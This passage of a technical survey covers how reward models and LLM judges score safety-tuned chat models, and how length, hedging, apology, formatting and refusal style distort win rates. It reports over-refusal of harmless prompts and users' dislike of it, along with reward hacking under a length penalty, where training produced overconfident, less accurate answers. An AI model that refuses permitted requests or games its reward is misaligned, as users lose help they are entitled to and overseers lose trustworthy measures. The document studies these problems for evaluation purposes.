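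Judges' bias towards their own model family often has little effect on rankings. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, judges were modestly lenient towards their own families across 7,489 decisions, but correcting for this barely changed how the models compared. *CoEval* (2026) removed every judge from the same vendor as the model under test, and no ranking changed. Those studies compare models from different developers, which often differ widely, whereas a safety-tuned model and its reference may be only a few points apart. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* cites one experiment in which judges favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, enough to hide a real fall in the win rate from 50% to 46%.

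### What separate evaluators and ensembles achieve

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (*West-of-N*, 2024) argue that the reward model used for optimisation should never grade the result. Their method improves a reward model by adding training pairs made from the best and worst of 64 responses to a prompt. They tested it with GPT-4 as a judge and with a separate rater trained on human preferences held out from the reward model. They also compared it with a rival method that trains on AI-written preference labels. When they generated those labels themselves, they used PaLM 2 to avoid training for the preferences of the grading model.

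On a summarisation task, the separate rater's judgments showed the original reward model's picks from 64 responses beating the starting model's ordinary responses 85.2% of the time, and the improved reward model's picks winning 90.4% of the time. The reward model's own scores could not have supported these comparisons, because it had chosen the responses. The rater isn't fully independent, since it is also a T5 model and its human labels come from the same collection, so the GPT-4 check is worthwhile.

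An ensemble combines several reward models, usually by averaging their scores, so that one model's mistake has less effect. In Eisenstein and colleagues' summarisation test, responses selected using a single reward model beat the starting model's responses in 85.3% of comparisons. Using five reward models built on the same pretrained copy raised this to 87.3%, and using five built on different copies raised it to 90.0%. The larger T5 model that scored these comparisons was trained on the same preference data, so the win rates may all be somewhat high.

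Some errors survived in ensembles of reward models because every member made them. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble of differently pretrained models, about half of an assistant's answers were in list format, compared with 8% of the responses in the preference data. Training with another such ensemble doubled the length of summaries. When the target was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made them less likely to contain errors but also less informative. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also concludes, from a mathematical analysis, that averaging removes independent errors but leaves shared ones.

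A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of adding scorers. If J scorers have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

independent scorers. With four scorers and a correlation of 0.56, the result is about 1.5. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, obtained roughly that value for four real evaluators. They measured errors against another learned model, whose own noise looks like an error shared by all four, so the true number may be higher.

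Afrin and Shihab also prove that no one can detect a shared error from the scores alone. If three reward models each add two points to any answer in list format, their scores are identical to those that three accurate models would give if people really valued lists that much. Agreement among the three Skywork and INF-ORM reward models in the IBM study of aligners therefore can't rule out a common bias. Ruling one out requires outside evidence, such as human labels or answers that a program can check.

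### Supervised tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised safety tuning trains a model to reproduce fixed answers. In the LLaMA study, the OpenAssistant reward model was not used to write or select those answers, so the training did not push the models towards its particular errors. Its scores could still be wrong about refusals or style. In reinforcement learning with a reward model, each update makes high-scoring responses more likely, so a later score from the same reward model mostly confirms that the training worked.

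Selection can bring some of that pressure back into supervised tuning. Filtering the safety answers with a reward model is best-of-n selection on the training data. Choosing among finished models has a similar effect. With 50 prompts, each win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. If six tuned versions were equally good and their errors independent, the highest of the six win rates would exceed the true rate by about 9 points on average. The chosen version needs testing on new prompts, preferably with an evaluator that was not used to choose it.

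Supervised tuning is also more prone to leakage from the source of its training answers. Li and colleagues measured 23.6% leakage with supervised tuning and 5.2% with DPO. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the large models wrote the training answers in the supervised runs but only chose between existing responses in the DPO runs. A study that avoids reinforcement learning still has to check where its safety answers came from.

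### Tracing the lineage of both models

Model cards, dataset descriptions and training code usually contain enough information for a basic check:

1. For the tuned model, list everything added since the reference model: who or what wrote the safety answers, which model filtered or ranked them, and which reward model guided training or the choice of the final version.
2. For the evaluator, list the base model, the preference datasets, the models that wrote the responses in them, and the people or models that labelled them.
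3. Look for names on both lists. If the evaluator itself guided the training, don't use its score as evidence of quality. If the two share preference data, a base model or a teacher, report the overlap and repeat the scoring with an unrelated evaluator.
4. Check whether the overlap also applies to the reference model. A base model common to both chat models should largely cancel out, but a teacher that wrote only the safety answers won't.
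5. Record missing information as unknown. Many developers don't disclose their training data, and an undocumented dataset may contain the same teacher's answers.

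## Length, style and tone: separating quality from surface features

A reward model not used to train the tuned model can still score it inaccurately, because safety tuning changes the style of responses as well as their content. A model trained on safe replies like those in the LLaMA study may apologise more often, add more caveats, or write a short paragraph where the reference model writes a numbered list. If the reward model gives higher or lower scores for any of these features regardless of quality, the win rate will change even when the answers are equally good.

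| Feature | Likely change after safety tuning | Likely effect on the tuned model's result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Shorter where it refuses, possibly longer where it adds warnings | Shorter answers lose with some older reward models and may gain with newer ones |
| Apologies | More | A gain with most LLM judges of safety, unknown for reward models |
| Hedging | More caveats and expressions of doubt | A loss |
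| Formatting | Fewer lists and less bold text | A loss with many reward models |

The entries in the table are inferences, because researchers have measured these biases on mathematics, general knowledge and chat responses, but not on responses from a safety-tuned model and its reference. The features also change together: a typical refusal is short, apologetic and unformatted, so we can't tell from its score which of these features affected it.

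### Length

Mathematics problems allow a clean test of length bias, because a wordier version of a correct solution is still correct. Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model attempt each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school questions, 100 times. For each problem they kept one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words. The same Llama model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. Five reward models scored the incorrect solution and both versions of the correct one. The table shows how often they scored each correct version above the incorrect solution.

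| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa, version 2 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

A reward model without length bias would have the same accuracy in both columns. The DeBERTa model couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when they were of similar length, and its 84% in the second column comes from scoring longer text higher. The four newer models have the opposite bias, against longer text. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. A padded but correct solution may deserve a lower score than a concise one, but it should still score higher than a wrong answer.

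The same change in a tuned model could therefore look like a loss under one reward model and a gain under another. If the tuned models in the LLaMA study gave slightly shorter answers, length bias in the earlier DeBERTa version could by itself explain why their win rates on ordinary prompts were just below half.

The direction of the bias also depends on the responses. On the varied responses in *RewardBench 2*, all five reward models' scores rose with length, with rank correlations from 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B to 0.61 for DeBERTa. Some of this correlation is legitimate, since a fuller answer is often better. Pooling responses across prompts also mixes prompts that need long answers with prompts that don't. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 responses to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation was 0.10. An evaluation compares responses to the same prompt, so it is more useful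 to check whether the difference in score rises with the difference in length.

### Hedging, agreement and formatting

To test hedging, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of short answers to questions from four benchmarks. They reasoned that a good reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer to the plain version only 0.7% of the time.

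A safety-tuned model that expresses more doubt will probably score lower for it, even where the doubt is justified. The penalty may be smaller in ordinary use, because the test answers were a single sentence, so the hedge made up much of the text. The experiment didn't cover warnings such as "see a doctor if this persists", which are different from doubt about the answer.

Vagueness seems to raise a response's score. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares reward models' preferences with people's on responses altered to exaggerate one stylistic feature. The reward models favoured vague and jargon-filled responses much more than people did, with a miscalibration above 50% for both features. The score of a partially compliant answer that stays general could therefore be too high or too low, depending on whether it reads as vague or unsure.

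Miscalibration was lowest, at about 15%, for structure such as lists and headings. People also liked structured responses, so much of the apparent formatting bias may be a preference that readers share.

Some reward models have stronger formatting biases than others. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) divides RewardBench pairs by whether the better response has more or less of a surface feature. FsfairX, an open reward model of about 7 billion parameters, picked the better response in 93% of pairs when that response had more paragraph breaks and 76% when it had fewer. For exclamation marks, the figures were 91% and 71%. GRM, a model of 2 billion parameters, had a much smaller gap for paragraph breaks, with 93% and 91%. The pairs in the two groups also differ in other ways, so the gaps are only rough measures of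 bias.

Agreement with the user can also affect the score. Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each reward model had answered correctly. The reward models then preferred the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. A safety-tuned model that disputes a user's false or hateful claim might therefore score lower than a reference model that agrees with the claim, although the experiment tested only factual questions. The reward models were also sensitive to where the correct option appeared in a list of choices, but this matters less here because both chat models receive the same prompt.

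### Apologies

The best evidence on apologies comes from LLM judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, collected 2,303 pairs of responses to safety-related prompts and asked 11 judges which response was safer. In one test, they paired each response with a copy that began with an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond. The rest of the text was unchanged, so a harmful answer remained just as harmful and the correct verdict was a tie.

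Most judges rated the apologetic copy as safer. Its share of wins minus its share of losses was 97 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 83 with GPT-4o. Command R Plus was almost neutral, at −2, and the smaller Command R favoured the other copy, at −49.

In a more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared two different models' responses and added the apology to all of one model's responses. This raised that model's win rate by 15 points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and lowered it by 8 when Command R was. The change was larger than 2 points for nine of the 11 judges. Lengthening responses without altering their meaning changed win rates by no more than 2.5 points, and adding a closing offer of help had almost no effect.

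The judges agreed with the human majority 62–71% of the time, and those that agreed more often were not consistently more resistant to the added text. If most of the safe responses in a test set contain an apology, a judge can match the human labels just by detecting apologies. A panel of three judges chosen partly for their opposing biases reduced this bias but did not remove it.

These judges answered a question about safety, and a reward model trained on general preferences may react differently. An evaluator can easily repeat the test with a reward model by adding an apology to 100 of the reference model's answers, scoring them again and averaging the changes. If the average change is as large as the usual gap between the two chat models, apologies could decide many comparisons. The evaluator should also try a milder apology that doesn't announce a refusal, because a response that says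 it can't help and then helps is contradictory and may deserve a lower score.

### Comparing responses of similar length

The simplest check for length bias is to divide the prompts by which response is longer and calculate a win rate for each group. The numbers here are invented:

| Tuned model's response | Prompts | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 150 | 60 | 40% |
| About the same length | 100 | 50 | 50% |
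| Longer | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 300 | 140 | 46.7% |

The tuned model wins half the comparisons at matched length. It appears slightly worse overall, with a win rate below 50%, because its response is shorter three times as often as it is longer. Length bias would produce this pattern if the two models were equally good.

A check on 100 matched prompts could still miss a real loss, because the 95% Wilson interval runs from 40% to 60%. The matched prompts may also be unusual. If they are mostly simple factual questions, the check provides little evidence about requests for advice or long explanations. The evaluator has to define "about the same length" before seeing the results, for example as a difference of less than 10% in word count. The evaluator should also look at which kinds of prompt fall into each group.

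### Adjusting by regression

Regression uses all the prompts instead of only the matched ones. In the best-known version, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates how often a model would beat a baseline model in AlpacaEval's 805 comparisons if the two answers were always equally long.

Dubois and colleagues model the probability of a win on instruction i as

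P(win) = logistic[θ + φ × tanh(Lᵢ / s) + ψγᵢ],

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), as in the Bradley–Terry formula. θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline. Lᵢ is its answer's length minus the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function flattens out for large values, so the difference between 500 and 600 extra words counts for less than the difference between 0 and 100. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities.

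Response length had a large effect on AlpacaEval win rates. "Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" reports that GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% when it was asked to be concise to 64.3% when it was asked to give as much detail as possible. Adjusting for length narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The adjustment also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although with a p-value of 0.07 the improvement could be chance.

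A study with two chat models can leave out the instruction term, which Dubois and colleagues estimated from the results of more than 120 models. For the invented data, suppose the tuned response is 100 words shorter in the first group, equal in the second and 100 words longer in the third. The standard deviation of the differences is 74.5 words, so tanh(Lᵢ / s) is −0.87, 0 or 0.87. Setting θ = 0 and φ = 0.465 reproduces the three win rates exactly, and the adjusted rate is logistic(0) = 50%. Its 95% interval runs from about 44% to 56%, narrower than the interval for the matched group alone. The extra precision depends on assuming that the length effect follows this curve.

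The same method works on score differences. If an evaluator fits a straight line to the score differences dᵢ against the differences in length, the intercept is the expected score difference at equal length. Dubois and colleagues point out that the formula can include other features in the same way, so an evaluator could add the difference in the number of list items or apologies.

### When a shorter answer really is worse

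Adjusting reward scores for length can remove a real effect of safety tuning. If tuning makes a model leave out steps that a user needs, its answers become both shorter and worse, and a regression that controls for length attributes part of the drop in quality to length.

Adjusting for length can hide real differences in quality, and refusals are the extreme case. Suppose a tuned model refuses 30 of 100 safe prompts in one short sentence each and loses all 30 comparisons. On the other 70, its responses are as long as the reference model's, and it wins 35. Its raw win rate is 35%, but its win rate at matched length is 50%, because matching on length excludes every refusal and so hides the over-refusal completely.

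Dubois and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tried to cheat their own measure. They cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, sparing only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-adjusted rate was 25.9%. Penalizing large values of φ reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. An evaluator should therefore count refusals first and apply a length adjustment only to prompts that both models answered. The evaluator should also report the raw rate for the whole set, because it includes the refusals.

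In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) directly compared adjusted rates with human choices. They prompted GPT-4 to answer in different ways and compared the results with its ordinary answers. One prompt, intended to improve quality, asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Human win rate | LLM judge, raw | LLM judge, length-controlled |
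|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

In all three cases, the raw rate was closer to the human one. People strongly disliked the concise answers, and the adjustment hid most of that dislike. Hu and colleagues explain the result by dividing quality into desirability, which covers properties such as correctness and consistency, and the amount of information, which usually grows with length. Removing the effect of length therefore also removes some of the value of the information.

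They also report that ten reward models scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest on average, and treat this as length bias. But the human raters preferred the answers in the same order, so the ranking alone doesn't show that the reward models were wrong.

The length-adjusted win rate estimates which model would win if both models' answers were the same length. The raw win rate describes the answers users would receive, so it is the relevant rate for a claim that a tuned model still answers well. Reporting both shows how much of the result depends on length. When they differ, reading perhaps 30 of the shorter losing responses will often show whether they lack useful steps or examples or just contain less repetition, which is not a loss of quality.

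Hu and colleagues propose matching lengths before the comparison instead of adjusting afterwards. They had GPT-4 write five reference answers to each instruction, one for each 200-word band up to 1,000 words, and compared each test answer with the reference in the same band. The judge's win rates then came within about 1 point of the human rates on the same comparisons. A safety study could ask the reference model for answers of the tuned model's length, but that instruction may change the quality of the answers. The result would describe the reference model under a length limit rather than in normal use.

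### Editing the reward model

Another approach removes the bias from the reward model itself. Fein and colleagues average the model's internal state over verbose solutions and over concise ones, and take the difference as the direction that represents verbosity. Before computing any score, they subtract the part of the internal state that lies along this direction:

h′ = h − (p · h)p,

where h is the internal state at the end of the response and p is the direction, scaled to length 1.

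With this edit, AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on the verbose solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%. DeBERTa's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, about chance, because its scores reflected little besides length. Average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.3%. A similar edit nearly eliminated the penalty for hedging. The method failed to correct for agreement with users, where reducing support for wrong suggestions also reduced support for correct ones or caused other losses.

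Shinoda and colleagues edit individual neurons instead. They find the neurons whose activity rises or falls most consistently with each of five features: length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They then hold those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values. The table compares this method with two length corrections on *RM-Bench*, using FsfairX. The more elaborate style belongs to the better response in easy pairs and to the worse response in hard pairs.

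| Version of FsfairX | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Local regression on length | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Neuron edit | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method avoids the losses on easy pairs that the other corrections cause. However, it did not reduce this reward model's bias, as shown by a slight fall in accuracy on hard pairs. It did a little better with GRM, raising hard-pair accuracy from 45.7% to 47.6%. The local regression overcorrected and left FsfairX with a strong preference for the plainer response. Overall accuracy was the same before and after, so it would not have revealed this reversal.

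*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) addresses cases where evaluators may not know in advance which bias matters for a new set of responses. The method learns a separate correction for each of several features, such as length, confidence and flattery. Given new responses, it ranks the features by how strongly the scores vary with each and by how much each correction would change the scores. It then applies the top-ranked corrections to the reward model's final layer, without needing human labels for the new responses.

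Across five reward models, combining several corrections improved accuracy by an average of 8.3 points on the hard part of *RM-Bench* and 6.9 points on JudgeBiasBench, another bias benchmark. The largest gain, 18.0 points, came on response pairs built from Chatbot Arena votes, in which style conflicts with people's choices. The original models averaged 33% on those pairs, so the corrected models were still right only about half the time. Tests made of style conflicts can't rule out overcorrection, because a scorer that always preferred the plainer response would do well on them. Liu and colleagues guard against this by limiting how much accuracy each correction may lose on ordinary preference data.

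An edited reward model is in effect a new evaluator, so it needs the same tests on refusals and safe prompts as any other. Running both the edited and original models is more informative than running only the edited one. If both give the tuned model a win rate near 50%, the bias that the edit targets probably doesn't explain the result.

### Does correcting one bias strengthen another?

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show that correcting one bias during training can worsen another. They trained a small Llama chat model by reinforcement learning with a Skywork reward model, subtracting a penalty for each response token. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training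 without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty was responsible.

Plausibly, the length penalty led training to use more confident wording because reward models already favour it and dropping hedges shortens a response. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that redirects training towards another, because the outcome depends on which responses the model learns to produce. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to show which it did.

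This result doesn't apply directly to evaluation. When an evaluator adjusts the scores of finished responses, no model is trained on the adjusted scores, so the adjustment can't make the responses more confident. Lamparth and colleagues place length-controlled AlpacaEval outside their proof because it scores what a trained model writes. They add that this benchmark doesn't report changes in other features. The problem can return if a developer uses the adjusted score to choose among many tuned versions of a model.

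Correlation between surface features is a problem for evaluation because adjusting for length can also change how much tone counts. In 14,375 responses to people describing personal conflicts, Lamparth and colleagues found that those endorsing the user's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. Adjusting for length in such data would also remove part of any effect of agreement from the score, but not all of it.

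A correction can also succeed on pooled data but fail among responses to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues applied local regression, the method that overcorrected FsfairX, to five reward models. It cut the average pooled correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five models now favoured shorter text. In three of those four, this bias was stronger than the original length bias, whether that had favoured longer or shorter text. An evaluator should therefore fit and test any correction on the differences between paired responses.

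## What human judges see that the score misses

Safety tuning changes how a model declines a request as well as how often. The model may refuse in one line, explain its refusal, suggest another topic, or give general information without the details. People react very differently to these responses, and a reward model with no length or formatting bias can still rank them in the wrong order.

### How people rate five kinds of response

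Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, recruited 480 people in the United States, who each rated eight responses, for a total of 3,840 evaluations. The study used 20 neutral-sounding questions, such as how to make fire without matches, and each came with a motive for the participant to adopt. For the fire question, the motive was either preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence of a crime.

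GPT-4o had written the responses in advance. Direct refusals gave no reason, explained refusals gave one, and redirections declined but offered related information. Partial compliance gave a general answer without mentioning that anything was missing. Full compliance answered the question completely. Each participant saw full compliance four times and each of the other responses once.

Participants used scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the averages implied by the published regression.

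| Response | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Ethical appropriateness | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 5.38 | 5.96 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.96 | 5.34 | 3.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 2.30 | 4.51 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 2.59 | 4.25 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 1.70 | 3.60 | 5.15 |

Partial compliance lowered satisfaction by 1.41 points compared with full compliance, and a direct refusal lowered it by 3.45. Explaining the refusal recovered only 0.77 points.

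People may like partial compliance partly because they don't notice what is missing. Participants rated it about as transparent as an explained refusal (4.41 against 4.25), although only the explained refusal disclosed that the chatbot was withholding something. They also rated how fully each response complied with the request, and partial compliance scored only 1.34 points below full compliance, while a direct refusal scored 4.18 points below. Someone who later needed the missing detail might be less satisfied.

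These ratings come from single exchanges in which participants role-played an assigned motive. The researchers could not check whether participants kept to that motive, and they did not balance the sample by age or background. People in other countries may react differently.

The choice of questions limits the results more. The set includes "How do vaccines work?" and a question about the benefits of a balanced diet. A chatbot given only such a question would have no reason to refuse, and the researchers had checked that no response contained harmful content. The study is good evidence about how people react when a model declines a harmless-looking request, but it doesn't show whether they would also prefer partial compliance when the request is openly dangerous.

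### How automatic scorers rank the same responses

Zheng and colleagues also scored the five kinds of response with five open reward models and with GPT-4o, which rated them from −3 to 3. Two of the reward models were from the Skywork series, two from the QRM series and one from the Tulu project. The scorers received each question in three versions, one with no motive, one with a benign motive and one with a malicious motive. The researchers used 45 neutral questions, including the 20 from the user study, and 440 requests from CASE-Bench, a test set of requests that sound harmful but can be harmless in context.

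On both sets, partial compliance often scored lowest of the four responses that withhold something. When the motive was malicious, several reward models scored direct refusal highest, although people liked it least.

The scorers' rankings also differed. On the harmful-sounding requests, the larger QRM model and the Tulu model ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while the others ranked it lower. A safety-tuned model that declined such requests would tend to lose to a compliant reference model under those two scorers and do better under the others.

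The evidence that reward models undervalue partial compliance is strongest for malicious motives. For neutral questions with benign motives, Zheng and colleagues describe the reward models as favouring full and partial compliance. This fits poorly with their broader statement that partial compliance often ranked last among the refusal strategies in every condition. Prompts in an ordinary evaluation state no motive, so evaluators should test whether their chosen reward model undervalues partial compliance instead of assuming that it does.

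Another difference is that participants reported how satisfied they would be as the person asking, whereas the people who label a reward model's training data often judge someone else's request, sometimes under a safety rule. If a prompt states a criminal purpose, a reward model that scores the refusal higher may therefore be correctly predicting its labellers' choices.

An invented example shows how much a win rate can depend on whether people or a reward model judge the refusals. Two tuned models decline the same 40 of 100 prompts, one with partial compliance and the other with direct refusals, and they answer the other 60 equally well. If people always preferred partial compliance, the first model's win rate would be 70%. If a reward model always scored direct refusals higher, it would be 30%. Real gaps would be smaller, because neither people nor reward models are so consistent.

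The nine chat models that Zheng and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely used partial compliance, so this error would have affected few of their responses. The error matters more for models trained to help as far as they safely can, like the one in OpenAI's study of safe completions.

### Why good average agreement can hide errors on refusals

Meta's Llama 2 project provides evidence in favour of reward scores. Its researchers had three people rate the quality of each response to a set of helpfulness and safety prompts on a scale from 1 to 7. Responses that people rated higher also received higher reward scores on average, and the researchers describe their reward models as well calibrated overall. This supports their use of the scores to compare successive versions of the chat model cheaply before asking people to judge the major ones.

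Responses with the same human rating received different scores, and the plot also shows this spread as a band of one standard deviation around each average. If the scores at one rating follow a normal distribution, about a third of them fall outside the band. So even though the average score rises with the human rating, the better of two responses may not score higher.

On Meta's helpfulness test set, the helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 63.2% of pairs overall. Agreement was 80.7% where annotators called one response significantly better, but 54.7% where they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. On the safety test set, the safety reward model agreed with annotators on 94.3% of pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, but on only 56.9% of pairs where both were safe, such as a blunt refusal and a careful partial answer.

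Errors on refusals can also disappear from an average because refusals are uncommon. Suppose that, of the responses people rate 2, 95% are ordinary answers that score −0.5 and 5% are direct refusals that score 0.5. Of the responses people rate 4, 95% are ordinary answers that score 0.5 and 5% are partial answers that score −1.5. The average scores are then −0.45 and 0.40, so the reward model still looks well calibrated. Yet it scores every direct refusal 2 points above every partial answer, even though people rate the partial answers higher.

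An evaluator who uses an open reward model may not get one as well calibrated as Meta's. For Llama 2, Meta kept collecting new labels on responses from its latest chat model, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on unfamiliar responses. Meta also tested OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model, from the project that supplied the scorer for the 2023 LLaMA study. Its preferences matched those of Meta's annotators on 53.8% of the helpfulness pairs and 53.4% of the safety pairs, barely better than chance. On Anthropic's preference data, its accuracy was about 68%.

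### How users and LLM judges treat refusals

Votes from Chatbot Arena show how people react when a model refuses their own requests. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, trained a classifier to sort the responses in 49,938 single-prompt comparisons. It separates ethical refusals, made for reasons of safety, law or morality, from technical refusals, which cite a limitation such as having no live data. The classifier correctly labeled 88% of held-out responses.

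Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, while ordinary answers won 36%. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won only 4%, while responses that raised an ethical concern and then answered won 27%. This suggests that users objected more to the missing answer than to the warning.

In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) gave the same pairs to two LLM judges. In the last two columns of the table, each tie counts as half a win.

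| Evaluator | Ethical refusals: wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate, ethical refusals | Win rate, technical refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena users | 8% | 41% | 51% | 28.5% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 19% | 50% | 40.5% | 34% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 15% | 58% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

The gap between GPT-4o's 31% win rate for ethical refusals and the users' 8% exaggerates their disagreement. Ethical refusals lost about as often with users as with GPT-4o, but users declared many more ties than the judges did, perhaps because both models had refused. Counting ties as half a win reduces the gap from 23 points to 12.

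A real difference remains, because users penalized ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both model judges, Llama 3 and GPT-4o, penalized technical refusals more. After Pasch adjusted for response length, similarity to the prompt and the type of competing response, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 23 with Llama 3 and 12 with GPT-4o. For technical refusals, the penalties were 20, 29 and 20 points, respectively.

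A safety study that used GPT-4o as its judge would therefore understate how much users dislike being refused on ethical grounds, making over-refusal look like a smaller problem than it is. Pasch did not test reward models, so each one needs to be checked for the size and direction of any such error.

Users' reactions depended on the prompt and on the wording of the refusal. OpenAI's moderation service flagged only 30% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals, and the rest included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of comparisons and lost 43%, while refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% and lost 55%. The win rate was also 9 points higher for each standard deviation of extra length in the refusal. A scorer tested only against a one-line stock apology may therefore behave differently with the longer refusals that a tuned model writes.

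Arena visitors choose to take part, and many come to compare models, so they may not resemble the users of a particular service.

### What user preferences leave out

People also like responses that a safety policy would forbid, so user satisfaction doesn't prove that a model behaved well. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study rated full compliance highest even when playing someone with a malicious motive. The averages below are calculated from the published regression coefficients.

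| Response | Satisfaction, benign motive | Satisfaction, malicious motive | Appropriateness, benign motive | Appropriateness, malicious motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Explained refusal | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

Participants disliked the three open refusals somewhat less when the motive was malicious. Zheng and colleagues conclude the opposite, that people with malicious motives react worse to refusals, based on separate terms in their regression. But one of those terms records whether the response suited the motive, which the motive and response fully determine in this design. The regression can't estimate such effects separately, so only the average for each combination of motive and response has a clear meaning.

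Even on the ethical scale, full compliance with requests made from a malicious motive averaged 5.8, higher than any alternative. Ratings from the person asking therefore can't show whether a model should have declined. The result isn't evidence that people approve of dangerous instructions, because the answers contained nothing harmful.

Arena votes have the same weakness. On prompts that the moderation service flagged as illicit, ethical refusals won 15% of comparisons and lost 34%. A reward model that matched those votes perfectly would often score a correct refusal below the competing response. Pasch takes no position on how often models should refuse. The later paper adds that refusals can protect children or meet legal duties even when users find them annoying.

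Satisfaction is also a poor guide to accuracy. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, but more satisfied with hallucinations, in which the AI invents false information, than with refusals. Explaining an occasional refusal raised satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91. If a tuned model admits ignorance where the reference model invents an answer, users may well prefer the reference model.

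What users do next can be just as hard to interpret. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) compared logged conversations that began with near-identical prompts, where the same chatbot had refused some users and answered others. In seven of the thirteen combinations of model and dataset that gave precise estimates, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, it had no clear effect. One of those six, for GPT-3.5-turbo, was an apparent increase of 8.2 points (interval −5.9 to 22.2). Kireyev attributes it to persistent users who retried the request, so another message doesn't always mean that the user was satisfied with the refusal.

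People also favor longer responses. In the Arena data, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with a win rate 10.8 points higher among users, compared with 5.8 points with GPT-4o as the judge and 13.5 with Llama 3. Apart from length, style also influences people's choices. In Meta's human evaluation of Llama 2, annotators sometimes preferred Llama 2's answer to a factual question for its style when both models were correct.

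Finally, people often disagree with one another for good reasons. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the causes of disagreement in human preference data into ten categories. Most disagreements came from causes such as unclear requests and differing tastes in style, not from careless labelling. Zhang and colleagues also found that standard reward models and LLM judges fail to account for such differences. Collecting more labels of the same kind won't help, because a single score still blends the differing preferences.

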